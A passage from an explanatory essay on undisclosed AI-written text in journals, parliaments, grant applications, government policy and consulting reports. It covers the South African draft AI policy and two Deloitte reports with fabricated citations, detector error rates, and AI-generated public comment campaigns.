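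About 70% of the 5,114 journals in the study had AI policies, nearly all of which required disclosure. AI text grew just as fast in those journals as in the others, which isn't surprising, since a disclosure rule doesn't forbid AI. Very few authors obeyed the rule, which is stronger evidence that the policies failed, although He and Bu note that some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers they studied.

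Even authors who disclose reveal little. Of the 51 statements in medical education, more than half described editing and about a quarter described transcription, while only three papers disclosed that AI had drafted text. Four or five of the statements were declarations that AI hadn't been used. Ans and colleagues use the term "safe" disclosure for naming the tool and describing its use superficially. If readers of papers react like readers of news, a vague statement is the sensible choice for authors who want to comply with the smallest penalty from readers.

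Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* attributes the silence to shame. He and Bu suggest this, but they measured papers, not motives, and they also mention that authors may not know the policies or may be unsure which uses count. BaHammam cites a *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers in which 28% had used AI to edit a manuscript and about 8% to write a first draft, and most of these users hadn't disclosed it. Many saw little difference between a chatbot and a grammar checker, so they failed to disclose their use without trying to conceal it. Others are more deliberate. In the same survey, as reported by Ans and colleagues, 17% of mid-career researchers had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they would be willing to.

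### When silence pays

For an author who does weigh it up, the choice is easy to model. Let d be what the author loses by disclosing (a cost here, not Cohen's d), x what the author loses if someone exposes hidden AI use, and p the probability of exposure. Disclosure costs d for certain and silence costs p·x on average, so silence pays when:

p < d/x

Suppose an author loses 0.15 by disclosing, which is close to the 15% loss of trust in the experiment with the dismissal letter, and three times as much, 0.45, if exposed. Silence then has the smaller expected loss when the chance of exposure is below a threshold of 0.15/0.45, or one third. An author who puts that chance at 5% expects to lose 0.0225 by staying silent and 0.15 by disclosing. Even if the loss from exposure were ten times the loss from disclosure, silence would be the better choice whenever the chance of exposure was below 10%.

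Schilke and Reimann's University of Arizona article *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) suggests that disclosure may be the better policy because being exposed is worse. That follows only if exposure is likely enough, and it is more likely for people who submit often. An author with a 5% chance of exposure on each of 20 papers has a 64% chance of being exposed at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). If disclosure would hurt that author only once, by creating a reputation as an AI user, then disclosure is the better choice. But if every disclosed paper or application loses marks, the harm from disclosure also accumulates, and silence may still be better for the author.

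A ban on AI work makes disclosure more expensive, because the author who admits to using AI now loses the whole application. These illustrative figures show what that does to the threshold:

| Policy | d | x | Silence pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI allowed, with today's penalty | 0.15 | 0.45 | 33% |
| AI banned, same cost of exposure | 0.40 | 0.45 | 89% |
| AI banned, heavier cost of exposure | 0.40 | 1.20 | 33% |
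| AI accepted as normal | 0.05 | 0.45 | 11% |

With the ban alone, an author who has used AI does better to stay silent unless exposure is almost certain. The institution would have to make the consequences of exposure nearly three times as severe to bring that threshold back to a one-in-three chance of exposure, or else catch about nine in ten of the people who hide their AI use. This matters to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which doesn't regard applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' own work.

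Some authors facing a ban will write the proposal without AI. If g is what an author gains by using AI, hidden use is worthwhile when g is greater than p·x. With a 5% chance of exposure and x = 0.45, any gain above 0.0225 is enough. A ban therefore works best on people who wouldn't lie anyway. It may well reduce the total amount of AI text, but a larger share of what remains will be undisclosed and come from less scrupulous authors.

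Paperwork also raises d. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* considers a rule that authors must hand over all their prompts and the AI's replies. Even modest use in one paper can produce hundreds of prompts, which the author would have to find, redact and anonymise, and the article predicts that some otherwise honest researchers would omit the disclosure. This fits the model, though the model leaves out conscience. Some people disclose against their own interest because they think they should, and more of them will do so if the rule is easy to follow.

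### The market for lemons

Hidden AI work can also hurt authors who don't use AI. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, compare this to the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose half the cars are bad, and a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and a bad one (a "lemon") $4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $7,000. If owners of good cars won't sell for less than $8,000, they leave the market. Only lemons remain, and once buyers realise this, the price falls to $4,000.

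Like the buyer, a grant panel that can't tell a carefully researched application from a hastily generated one has to discount all of them, including those whose authors spent months on the groundwork. Those authors then get less for their effort, so some will stop making it, and the panel will have to discount applications even more. Castellacci and colleagues argue that voluntary disclosure won't stop this, because it disadvantages the author who discloses while the benefit goes to everyone.

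In Akerlof's used-car market, sellers of good cars would gladly prove their cars' quality. Authors who don't use AI could likewise state that they don't, as a few did in the medical education journals. But a false denial is as easy to write as a true one, so these statements help only if someone can check them.

The argument also assumes that AI applications are lemons. Readers of a good application lose little by not knowing how the author produced it. Castellacci and colleagues reply that grants and jobs depend on predictions about the applicant as well as on the work submitted. A panel reads a proposal partly to judge whether the applicant can do the research, and a proposal written by AI is little evidence of that. The reply is convincing for a young scientist's fellowship but less so for a water-meter bill, because a city doesn't need its councillor to be able to draft the next bill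 unaided.

Castellacci and colleagues show that the conditions for such a decline in trust exist, not that evaluators have already lost trust in submissions generally. They say 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose AI use, but BaHammam, the source they cite, gives 1.7% of radiology papers. They report one sign that careless text is getting through. An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers found one fabricated reference per 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, compared with one per 2,828 in 2023.

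### Undisclosed AI text in two parliaments

Legislatures are harder to study than journals because few politicians say how they write. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built one detector for the British Parliament and another for the Swedish one. The Swedish texts are motions, in which members propose measures for parliament to decide on. The British texts are written statements from Hansard, the official record, which ministers use mostly to announce or report things. Some press reports call the British texts motions or speeches, and the paper also uses the word "motions" for both countries' texts.

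To train each detector, the researchers took 1,400 texts from 2014 to 2020 and treated them as human-written because they predate ChatGPT. Google's Gemini summarised each text, and a model then wrote a full text from the summary alone, as a busy politician might ask it to. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions and half of the British ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the other half.

The detector gives each word and each pair of neighbouring words a weight, which is positive if the word or pair is more typical of the AI versions and negative if it is more typical of the human ones. It adds up the weights in a passage and labels the passage AI-written if the total is zero or more. On paragraphs not used in training, it was right 95% of the time in English and 97% in Swedish.

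The researchers then applied the detectors to texts from 2021 onwards in two ways. One method scored each text as a whole. The other scored every paragraph of at least 30 words, ignored paragraphs with totals too close to zero to be reliable, and flagged the text if at least one paragraph looked AI-written. Almost nobody in parliament could have used a language model in 2021, so the researchers used that year's texts to measure the false positive rate, the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags.

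| | UK, 2021 | UK, 2026 (to April) | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 (to April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one paragraph flagged | 2.35% | 15.45% | 0.99% | 9.43% |
| Whole text flagged | 0.13% | 2.12% | 0.03% | 6.47% |

Some of the texts flagged in 2026 must be false alarms too. If the false positive rate has stayed the same and the detectors miss nothing, about 13% of the British statements and 8.5% of the Swedish motions contained an AI paragraph. The British figure is a little less certain, because the share of statements flagged was already 3.5% in 2022, and ChatGPT only came out on 30 November of that year. Ordinary changes in subject or style can therefore apparently move the share by a percentage point, but they are unlikely to explain a rise to 15%.

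Suvanto and colleagues warn against comparing the countries, because the languages differ and the models handle them differently. Within each country, though, the whole-text and paragraph measures suggest different habits. Most of the flagged British statements had AI-like paragraphs in a text that looked human overall. In Sweden, the number of motions that looked AI-written as a whole was about two-thirds of the number with at least one flagged paragraph.

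The researchers also searched the texts for the names of chatbots and related terms, and checked the matches by hand. None of the texts disclosed AI use. The paper calls this an "egregious violation" of guidelines, which seems too strong, since it also acknowledges that none of those guidelines are binding. The detector results don't show whether a politician took a policy from a chatbot or had it tidy up a draft, or why anyone stayed silent. The study does establish that Porto Alegre was not an isolated case, and that members of a national parliament now receive a substantial number of proposals containing undisclosed AI text.

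### AI writing in grant applications

Grant applications are usually confidential, which makes it hard to compare funded applications with rejected ones. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained the applications that two large US research universities had submitted to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), including those that were rejected. To measure AI use, they estimated the share of sentences in each application's abstract that a language model had modified. They did this by comparing the abstract's vocabulary with that of abstracts from 2021 and of versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten.

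AI use in grant applications rose sharply from 2023, and the applications split into two groups, one with an estimated share of AI-modified sentences close to zero and the other with a share of around 10 to 15%. At the NIH, an application at the 75th percentile of AI use was about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than one at the 25th percentile. There was no significant difference at the NSF.

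The researchers compared each investigator's applications with one another, controlling for the year, the field and the amount requested, so the NIH result doesn't just reflect better scientists using more AI. But Qian and colleagues say they report correlations, which don't prove that AI won anyone a grant. Scientists might use AI most on the applications they care about and have polished in other ways, or might have turned to AI at the same time as they moved to a more fundable topic. The two universities may also not be typical, and an abstract is a small part of an application.

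If AI did help, it may have been by making proposals more conventional. Applications with more AI text were closer in content to what the same agency had funded the year before. Style alone doesn't explain this, because when the researchers had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the abstracts stayed almost as distinctive as before. But conventionality can't be the whole explanation for success, because NSF applications with more AI text were also less distinctive and had no better chance of being funded. NIH awards with more AI text also led to about 5% more publications in the first year or two, but not to significantly more highly cited ones.

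The study compared applications by how much AI text they seemed to contain, not by what the applicants had declared, so it doesn't show the effect of hiding AI use. It does suggest why an applicant might not want to give up AI, which is the g that makes concealment worthwhile in the model above.

Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, studied a much larger sample, but only of successful applications. It comprised 221,425 abstracts from the NSF, the NIH and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder. Naser tracked how often 68 words and phrases that language models overuse appeared in them. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 51.9% at the NSF, 27.3% at the NIH and 53.6% at UKRI, while the length of abstracts and sentences barely changed.

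Naser estimated how many abstracts had substantial AI help by measuring how many used more of these words than almost any abstract did before ChatGPT. For example, 1% of the earlier abstracts were by definition above their 99th percentile, so if 5% of the later ones are above that level, the excess is 4 percentage points. Depending on the cutoff, the excess was 4.0 to 8.4 points at the NSF, 1.4 to 3.7 at the NIH and 2.8 to 6.8 at UKRI. Naser treats these as minimum figures, because an abstract written with a lot of AI help doesn't necessarily contain an extreme number of the words.

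The frequency of the words has since fallen from its peak at the NSF and UKRI. Scientists may be using AI less, or newer models may use different words, and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone. A funder that writes a list of suspicious words into its procedures therefore risks having it go out of date within a couple of years.

### What a detector can establish about one document

Estimates for thousands of documents can be fairly good even if the detector is often wrong about particular ones, because researchers can measure its error rate on older texts and subtract it. This correction doesn't work for a single application, because a 2% error rate doesn't show whether the detector was wrong about that one. He and Bu therefore say their method gives estimates for groups, not verdicts on individual manuscripts.

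Out of 1,000 British statements from 2026, the paragraph test would flag about 155. If the false positive rate is still 2.35%, about 20 of those contain no AI text, so an accusation based on the flag alone would be wrong about one time in eight. In 2021 it would have been wrong every time. The chance that a flagged author used AI depends on how common AI use is among the people being tested, so it can't be calculated from the detector's advertised accuracy alone. If 1% of a funder's 1,000 applicants used AI, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 9 applicants who used AI and about 20 who didn't.

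Scoring a whole text is safer, because a longer passage gives the detector more evidence. Only one text from before ChatGPT was wrongly flagged in each country. One error is too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the true rates could easily be several times higher. Detectors also tend to work best on the kind of document they were trained on, so a low error rate on Swedish motions may not hold for a consultant's report.

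False alarms affect some writers more than others. Suvanto and colleagues cite research suggesting that detectors are biased against neurodivergent writers and people writing in a second language, and He and Bu warn that detectors may also flag the formulaic prose of some technical fields. A false accusation can damage a career and cause serious distress. In the model above, an honest author who is wrongly flagged loses x just as a concealer does, so an institution that raises x to deter concealment also makes each false accusation more harmful.

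Careful reading doesn't reliably detect AI text. The physicists identified most of the AI-generated research plans in a blind review, but in several studies that Suvanto and colleagues cite, people did little better than chance. Many commercial detectors give only a number, but the detector that Suvanto and colleagues built also shows how much each word contributed to the score, so someone accused of using AI can see the grounds and dispute them.

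Even a perfect detector would show only that a model produced the wording, not where the ideas, argument and evidence came from. A fabricated reference is better evidence of a real fault, because a reader can confirm that the cited source doesn't exist, and the author is responsible for the reference regardless of how it got into the text.

It is reasonable to question an applicant whose proposal has been flagged as AI-written, as long as the person asking remembers how often flags are wrong. A funder can ask for notes, earlier drafts or the reasoning behind the budget. An honest applicant can usually answer, and so can one who used AI and then did the groundwork.

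## People and firms that put their names to AI work

Few decision makers ask for notes or earlier drafts when someone they trust has signed a proposal. This makes AI work harder to detect when it comes through a human front, meaning a person or organisation that presents AI work as its own, knowingly or not. Readers treat a name as evidence that its owner did the work, so a front can affect a decision even if nobody lies.

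### How a signature replaces a check

A person or firm signs a text that an AI wrote in whole or in part. The decision maker takes the signature as proof that the signatory checked the contents, and so skips checks they would have made if the text were unsigned or labeled as AI work.

It used to be fairly safe to assume that someone who signed a report had checked it. A consultant who cited a book had usually at least found it, since inventing one was risky and saved little time. An AI can now write the footnote without anyone looking for the book, and readers can't tell from the signature whether anyone did.

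Skipping the check can be sensible, because checking takes time. Let q be the reader's estimate of the chance that a document contains a serious error that a check would find, L the loss if the error gets through, and k the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when:

q > k/L

If looking up every reference takes 8 hours, and a false one would take 200 hours of rewriting and apologies, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a false reference is above 8/200, or 4%. A reader who thinks a respected firm's report has a 1% chance of containing a false reference will skip the check. If the reader learns that a chatbot completed the references and raises the estimate to 20%, the check becomes worthwhile.

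Extra signatures may do little to catch false references. Suppose an official who checks the references has a 90% chance of noticing a false one. If three officials all check, they all miss it 0.1% of the time (0.1³). If each trusts the other signers and checks only one document in ten, each has a 9% chance of noticing it, and all three miss it about 75% of the time (0.91³).

### South Africa's draft AI policy

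South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment at meetings on 25 March and 1 April 2026. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, signed a notice in the Government Gazette of 10 April that gave the public two months to respond, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Two weeks later, the news site News24 revealed that the draft's reference list contained sources that don't exist, as Ndlovu reported in *The AI policy that AI broke* (2026). Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports as many as six false references.

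*Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations* (Schutters, 2026) links the false sources to three of the draft policy's six pillars. The draft cited "Müller Schmidt 2024" to justify its categories of high-risk AI, its approach to data sovereignty, and its regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. That article doesn't exist, although the journal does. The ideas may still be good. The draft loosely followed the European Union's AI Act, which the drafters could have discussed directly.

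Malatsi said the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. That inference covers only the references and leaves open whether an AI also wrote any of the policy's argument. In September he said his side had given the department very robust feedback from the first draft onwards, as Schutters reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026), but hadn't examined the sources. Whitehead (2026) took the headline *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* from that admission. So people read the draft, perhaps closely, but they commented on the argument and took the references on trust.

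Malatsi promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance, and by June the department had suspended two officials while it investigated. Cabinet approved the withdrawal only that month, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The formal notice appeared on 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments.

Malatsi also set up an independent panel of experts to review the draft. Reuters reported the new target in *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). The department planned to send the new version to cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment two months later. By late October the cabinet date had slipped to March 2027, with public comment to follow, as van Rooyen reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026). In November, officials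 told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft, according to Whitehead's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026). Looking up the original draft's references would probably have taken one person a few days. The failure to do so has been followed by a delay of about a year, though some of that may come from rewriting the policy itself.

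### Where a declaration would have prompted a check

The draft went from its authors to the department's quality reviewers, then to the minister, to cabinet, and into the Gazette. A declaration of AI use would have helped most when the draft reached the quality reviewers, because their job was to find mistakes. If they had known that an AI had supplied some of the references, they could have checked the references first.

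The same note could have helped Malatsi's side, which was already commenting on drafts but had not looked at the bibliography. A declaration would have been less useful once the draft reached cabinet, because ministers with a full agenda won't look up journal articles. Still, one of them might have asked whether anyone had checked the references.

A busy reviewer might well have ignored the disclosure "We used AI in preparing this policy", because it now applies to so many documents. "An AI supplied these references and we haven't verified them" would have been harder to ignore, and having to write it would probably have prompted the people submitting the policy to check the references.

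Relying on declarations has a weakness, because a drafter careless enough to leave references unchecked may be careless about the declaration too. The department could have caught the false sources without any declaration by looking up every reference in every policy, whoever wrote it. A declaration is most useful to an institution that can't check every reference and has to choose what to check.

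### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte for independent advice on whether the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for people on welfare, was working as intended. DEWR paid about A$440,000 for a statement of assurance and a final report dated 4 July 2025. A buyer of assurance pays mostly for someone else's checking, so an unchecked report is worth much less to that buyer.

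Deloitte described two uses of AI in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. It used a ChatGPT-based tool, which DEWR had agreed to in advance, to analyse the system's computer code. Shortly before issuing the report, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool called MyAssist to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

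Deloitte called the second use "publishing related tasks", which sounds like editing, but a tool that adds a nonexistent book is supplying evidence, which is part of a report's substance. The request to tidy the footnotes therefore led to a small amount of AI authorship, probably without anyone intending it. Deloitte also wrote that staff had given the tool the complete source list, so it is unclear why the tool invented anything.

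The false material in Deloitte's report included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams. The report also cited an article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, in support of modular system design. According to the journalist who raised the errors, the real article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The report misspelled a judge's name and quoted the judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order in Amato, a leading case on robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for claiming debts from welfare recipients. The order has no such paragraphs. A false quotation about the law is worse than a false footnote in this report because Deloitte's job was partly to compare the system with the law.

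In emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), an official reviewing the draft on 1 July, before delivery, listed three dead links and several broken web addresses in the footnotes as formatting issues. Dead links are common, and these may not have belonged to the false references. But an official who knew that a chatbot had completed the footnotes would have had reason to check the other links and look up the cited books.

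A welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted the *Australian Financial Review*, which questioned DEWR on 22 August. That day Deloitte assured DEWR that the problems were "limited to the footnotes and reference list only", as HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports. Five days later the newspaper asked about the false quotation.

On 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, disputed this in a letter that DEWR also released. She wrote that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never told DEWR that AI was the cause. She added that Deloitte acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and she asked it to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. The Greens, a political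 party that wanted a harsher penalty, said in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* that Deloitte repaid that sum, about 22% of the price.

Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September and maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings. In its covering letter, it mentioned a new note on the agreed code-analysis tool, but none on the tools that had probably caused the errors. Joanne Gorton, Deloitte Australia's chief executive, apologised in October. In the apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes" and didn't mention AI. This explanation is hard to reconcile with its letter of 2 September, in which it said its review had followed company policy but missed some errors. In December, officials told senators that the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place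 on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

Deloitte's findings may be right. Many of the report's footnotes cite interviews and internal documents, which a false book title doesn't affect. But an academic quoted by Futurism pointed out that the corrected version replaced single false references with five or more real ones, which suggests that the original claims hadn't come from any particular source. DEWR's list of references supports this. Next to the false article by Adams, on lessons from the social security system, it lists a real article by Adams, on the structure of the information commissioner's office, as Deloitte's reference. Any finding that depended on a false reference lost its support, and even where the finding didn't depend on it, the footnote gave readers a false reason to believe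 the finding.

### Deloitte's report for Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte just under C$1.6 million for a plan to deal with its shortage of nurses and doctors. The province published the 526-page report in May 2025. That November, The Independent, a local news outlet, found at least four citations of research that doesn't exist. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes false papers that the report used in cost-effectiveness analyses, and real researchers credited with work they hadn't done. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

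Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations", not to write the report, and that it stood by its recommendations. Tomblin Murphy suspected heavier use, but false citations alone can't confirm or rule that out. Nobody had announced a refund when Paoli wrote.

The provincial health department also stood by the report, arguing that its long-term value was in a model for forecasting staff needs, which the false citations didn't affect. That is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't cover the cost-effectiveness analyses, where a false study could make a measure look like better value than it is.

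Chris Bruce, a resident of the province, complained to its accounting watchdog, Chartered Professional Accountants of Newfoundland and Labrador (CPA NL), which opened an investigation. In May 2026 it concluded that it couldn't continue. Brake (2026) explains why in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*. The province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that isn't registered with CPA NL. The accounting firm, Deloitte LLP, is registered but had no part in the report. The work was management consulting, which the province doesn't regulate the way it regulates auditing, and no CPA NL member had worked on it. CPA NL therefore never judged whether Deloitte had done anything wrong.

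Bruce called this "reputational laundering", meaning that Deloitte's consultants borrow the good name of its accountants. In the context of AI, laundering usually means something slightly different, which is passing an AI's work through a human so that it gains credibility or can't be traced to its source. The report carries the shared Deloitte brand throughout and identifies the company behind it only on the last page. Ryan Stack, an accounting professor, agreed that the consulting side benefits from the auditors' reputation. None of this breaks a rule, and an official who signs a contract ought to know which company is on the other side. But a minister or a nurse who reads "Deloitte" on the cover could reasonably, though wrongly, assume that professional standards applied to the contents.

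A client can also end up defending the work it bought. Brake reports that internal emails list Deloitte among those who approved the government's first draft reply to The Independent, and that Deloitte then asked for a small edit. The health department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm how long the firm's review would take. The minister disliked the draft and wrote her own reply, so Deloitte may have had little influence on what the public read.

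The Education Accord, the same province's ten-year plan for schools, also contained false citations from an AI. Its authors, Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, said the errors had probably entered inside government after they submitted their draft, and a government spokesperson's later statement seemed to confirm this, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. If so, Burke and Goodnough's names were put to text they had never seen. Even if they had truthfully declared that they used no AI, the declaration would have misled readers of the final version. Whoever last changes a document's substance needs to make the declaration, or at least update it.

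### False content, absent checking and hidden origin

In these cases, the content was false, nobody checked it properly, and readers didn't know that an AI had produced it. Critics often treat these three failures as one. Australia's report appears twice in the table because Deloitte handled its two uses of AI very differently.

| Case | False content | Absent checking | Hidden origin |
|---|---|---|---|
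| South African draft policy | As many as six invented sources | The minister's side didn't examine the references | Apparently, since the minister had to infer AI's role |
| Deloitte in Australia, citations and case summary | Invented works and a false quotation | A review missed errors | Yes, from the client and the public |
| Deloitte in Australia, code analysis | None reported | Deloitte says it reviewed the output | Not from the client, but the public learned of it in the corrected version |
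| Deloitte in Newfoundland and Labrador | At least four false citations | Nobody caught them before publication | Deloitte acknowledged AI use after the press found the errors |

Any of the three can occur without the others. A person can invent a source without AI, and a report can be accurate even if nobody discloses that an AI wrote it. An author can also declare AI use and still submit nonsense. The Porto Alegre ordinance's origin was hidden, but the council's lawyer did check the text to some extent.

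Fixing one of these failures leaves the others. Deloitte replaced its false references, but readers still had to trust the same firm about everything they couldn't look up. Newfoundland and Labrador responded by requiring suppliers to declare how they intend to use AI, which addresses hidden authorship. But a declaration would have removed false citations only if an official had then looked for them, and an official who checked the citations would have found the false ones without knowing about the AI.

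Hiding AI authorship is the least harmful of the three when someone has thoroughly checked the document. The main harm is that readers spend their limited checking time on the wrong things. For example, DEWR's reviewer spent some of that time on missing page numbers.

### Whether taking responsibility is enough

Some people argue that a person who signs a document and takes full responsibility for it doesn't need to disclose the tools used to write it. Nobody asks an engineer which software they used to draw a bridge, and a consulting firm's clients don't expect to be told which junior analyst wrote each page. This approach also spares honest authors the disclosure penalty, doesn't depend on unreliable AI detectors, and treats a false reference as equally bad whether a person or an AI invented it. Nanda proposed a version of it when he suggested that LessWrong authors declare that they stand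 by their text.

A signature protects a decision maker only if the signatory can make good the loss and somebody can insist on it. Deloitte's refund in Australia covered less than a quarter of the fee. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the body that disciplines accountants found it had no power over the company that wrote the report. The people with the most at stake, such as patients waiting for a nurse or someone who loses a welfare payment, have no contract with the consultants. In South Africa, Malatsi withdrew the policy quickly and publicly, to his credit, but the people known to have been suspended were officials.

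Holding signatories responsible also comes too late for some purposes. A cabinet deciding whether to publish a policy wants to avoid the mistake, and suspending two officials afterwards doesn't help it do that. The prospect of punishment should make signatories more careful, but a signatory who believes the references are fine has no reason to fear it.

The Australian case shows that telling clients how AI was used also helps them find the remaining errors. If an analyst mistyped a few footnotes, the client should check the footnotes, but if an AI completed the citations and also shortened a summary of a court case, the client should check that summary too. In its first explanation, Deloitte pointed DEWR only to the footnotes, and a journalist found the false quotation. Deloitte's own policy required staff to tell clients about AI use, so the firm hadn't accepted that taking responsibility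 for the work was enough without disclosure.

The defence is much stronger when the signatory has checked the work. An author who has opened every source, confirmed that it supports the claim, and can explain each figure gives a reader most of what an AI declaration would. This is achievable for a short bill or a grant budget, but it may not be for a 526-page report. In that case the reader needs to know which parts an AI produced and which of those nobody has verified. Writing "I take full responsibility" doesn't provide that information, and it has no consequences for the signatory until something goes wrong.

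### The cases that come to light

Outsiders exposed the South African policy and both Deloitte reports by finding references to works that don't exist. Such errors are easy to confirm, and an academic reading about welfare law may notice a citation to a book that a colleague never wrote. Deloitte's AI-assisted code analysis in Australia has attracted no similar complaint. It may have been sound, but hardly anyone outside DEWR and Deloitte could have tested it.

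The exposed cases are therefore weak evidence of how often hidden AI work is wrong. Suppose 1,000 official reports contain undeclared AI work, 50 of them have false references, and journalists discover only 20 of those 50. Every report in the news would have false references, although 95% of all the reports would have none.

Known cases can also understate the problem, because some serious errors leave no visible trace. A staffing forecast can have perfect footnotes and a bad assumption about how many nurses will retire, and nobody may find out for ten years. Deloitte's MyAssist used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old models. If newer models invent fewer sources, outsiders will lose their easiest way of noticing unchecked AI work, whether or not the rest of it has improved.

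## One model behind many apparent voices

A decision maker who can't check a proposal may judge it by how many people support it. This is reasonable, because people who reach the same conclusion separately are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. But if the supporters took their conclusion from the same AI, they may all be repeating one mistake, and a decision maker who doesn't know about the AI can't take that into account.

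### Why agreement has to be independent

Suppose a councillor puts the odds that a new rule will work at 1 to 100. Experts are twice as likely to endorse a rule that would work as one that wouldn't, so each independent endorsement doubles the odds. Endorsements from ten experts who studied the question separately multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the chance that the rule will work to about 91%. If all ten instead passed on the same answer from one equally reliable model, the councillor has only one independent endorsement, so the odds only double and the chance is about 2%.

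Even a slight suspicion of copying greatly weakens the evidence from the endorsements. Suppose each expert endorses 80% of the rules that would work and 40% of those that wouldn't, and the councillor thinks there is a 1% chance that all ten endorsements came from one model. Ten separate experts would all endorse a bad rule only about once in 10,000 times, so if the rule is bad, copying is by far the more likely explanation for their agreement. Allowing for the 1% chance of copying reduces the multiplier from 1,024 to about 28, and the chance that the rule will work to 22%. Experts who did work separately therefore lose most of their influence if they can't show it.

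Real cases fall between these extremes. People who use the same model ask it different questions and reject some of its answers. Even before AI models, people who read the same newspaper were not fully independent.

The calculation also applies only to whether the rule would work. If the councillor wants to know how many residents object to it, a thousand residents who sign the same form letter are still a thousand objectors. Schneier and Nathan Sanders write in *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, a 2023 essay, that it shouldn't matter whether an AI helped to write a text if it matches what a real person wants to say. That is right about counting objectors. But a form letter is visibly a copy, whereas an AI can word every letter differently, which makes the residents seem to have thought about the rule separately.

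### Counting comments and letters

US federal agencies must invite public comments on most new rules. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) point out that the law requires agencies to consider the arguments in these comments but not the number of comments. Both have handled such comments in government, and they say high counts still attract attention.

People can inflate a comment count without AI. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the government's website could state that it represented up to 999,999 people. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters said a rule about federal grants had received 500,000 comments, but the true figure was about 164,000.

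In 2017 a campaign against net neutrality rules sent the Federal Communications Commission more than 8 million comments, and a student who supported the rules used a simple program to send 7 million. The fraud was easy to spot because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner warn that language models remove this sign of fraud.

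Kreps and Kriner had tested the danger in 2020 with GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3 produced new letters from these examples. A program emailed 32,398 human and AI letters to about 7,100 state legislators. Each legislator was sent about five, one every other day, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*.

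Legislators replied to 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the AI letters. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health, but the rate for AI letters was about 4 percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of the AI letters had obvious faults, such as one that introduced its writer as Rebecca Johnson, a single father.

A current model would rarely make that mistake, so the gap of 1.9 points is now mainly of historical interest. A reply also shows only that an office thought the letter worth answering, not that the letter changed anyone's vote. Kreps expects democratic institutions to adapt. She argues in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (2023) that the move from letters to email was a bigger change than the move from template emails to GPT-3. That may be true of the effort involved, but an office can recognise a template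 more easily than an email written by GPT-3.

### The campaigns against air-quality rules

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. The agency, which regulates air quality for 17 million people, usually gets fewer than ten comments on a proposal. It had received more than 20,000 against this one. They came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for campaigns.

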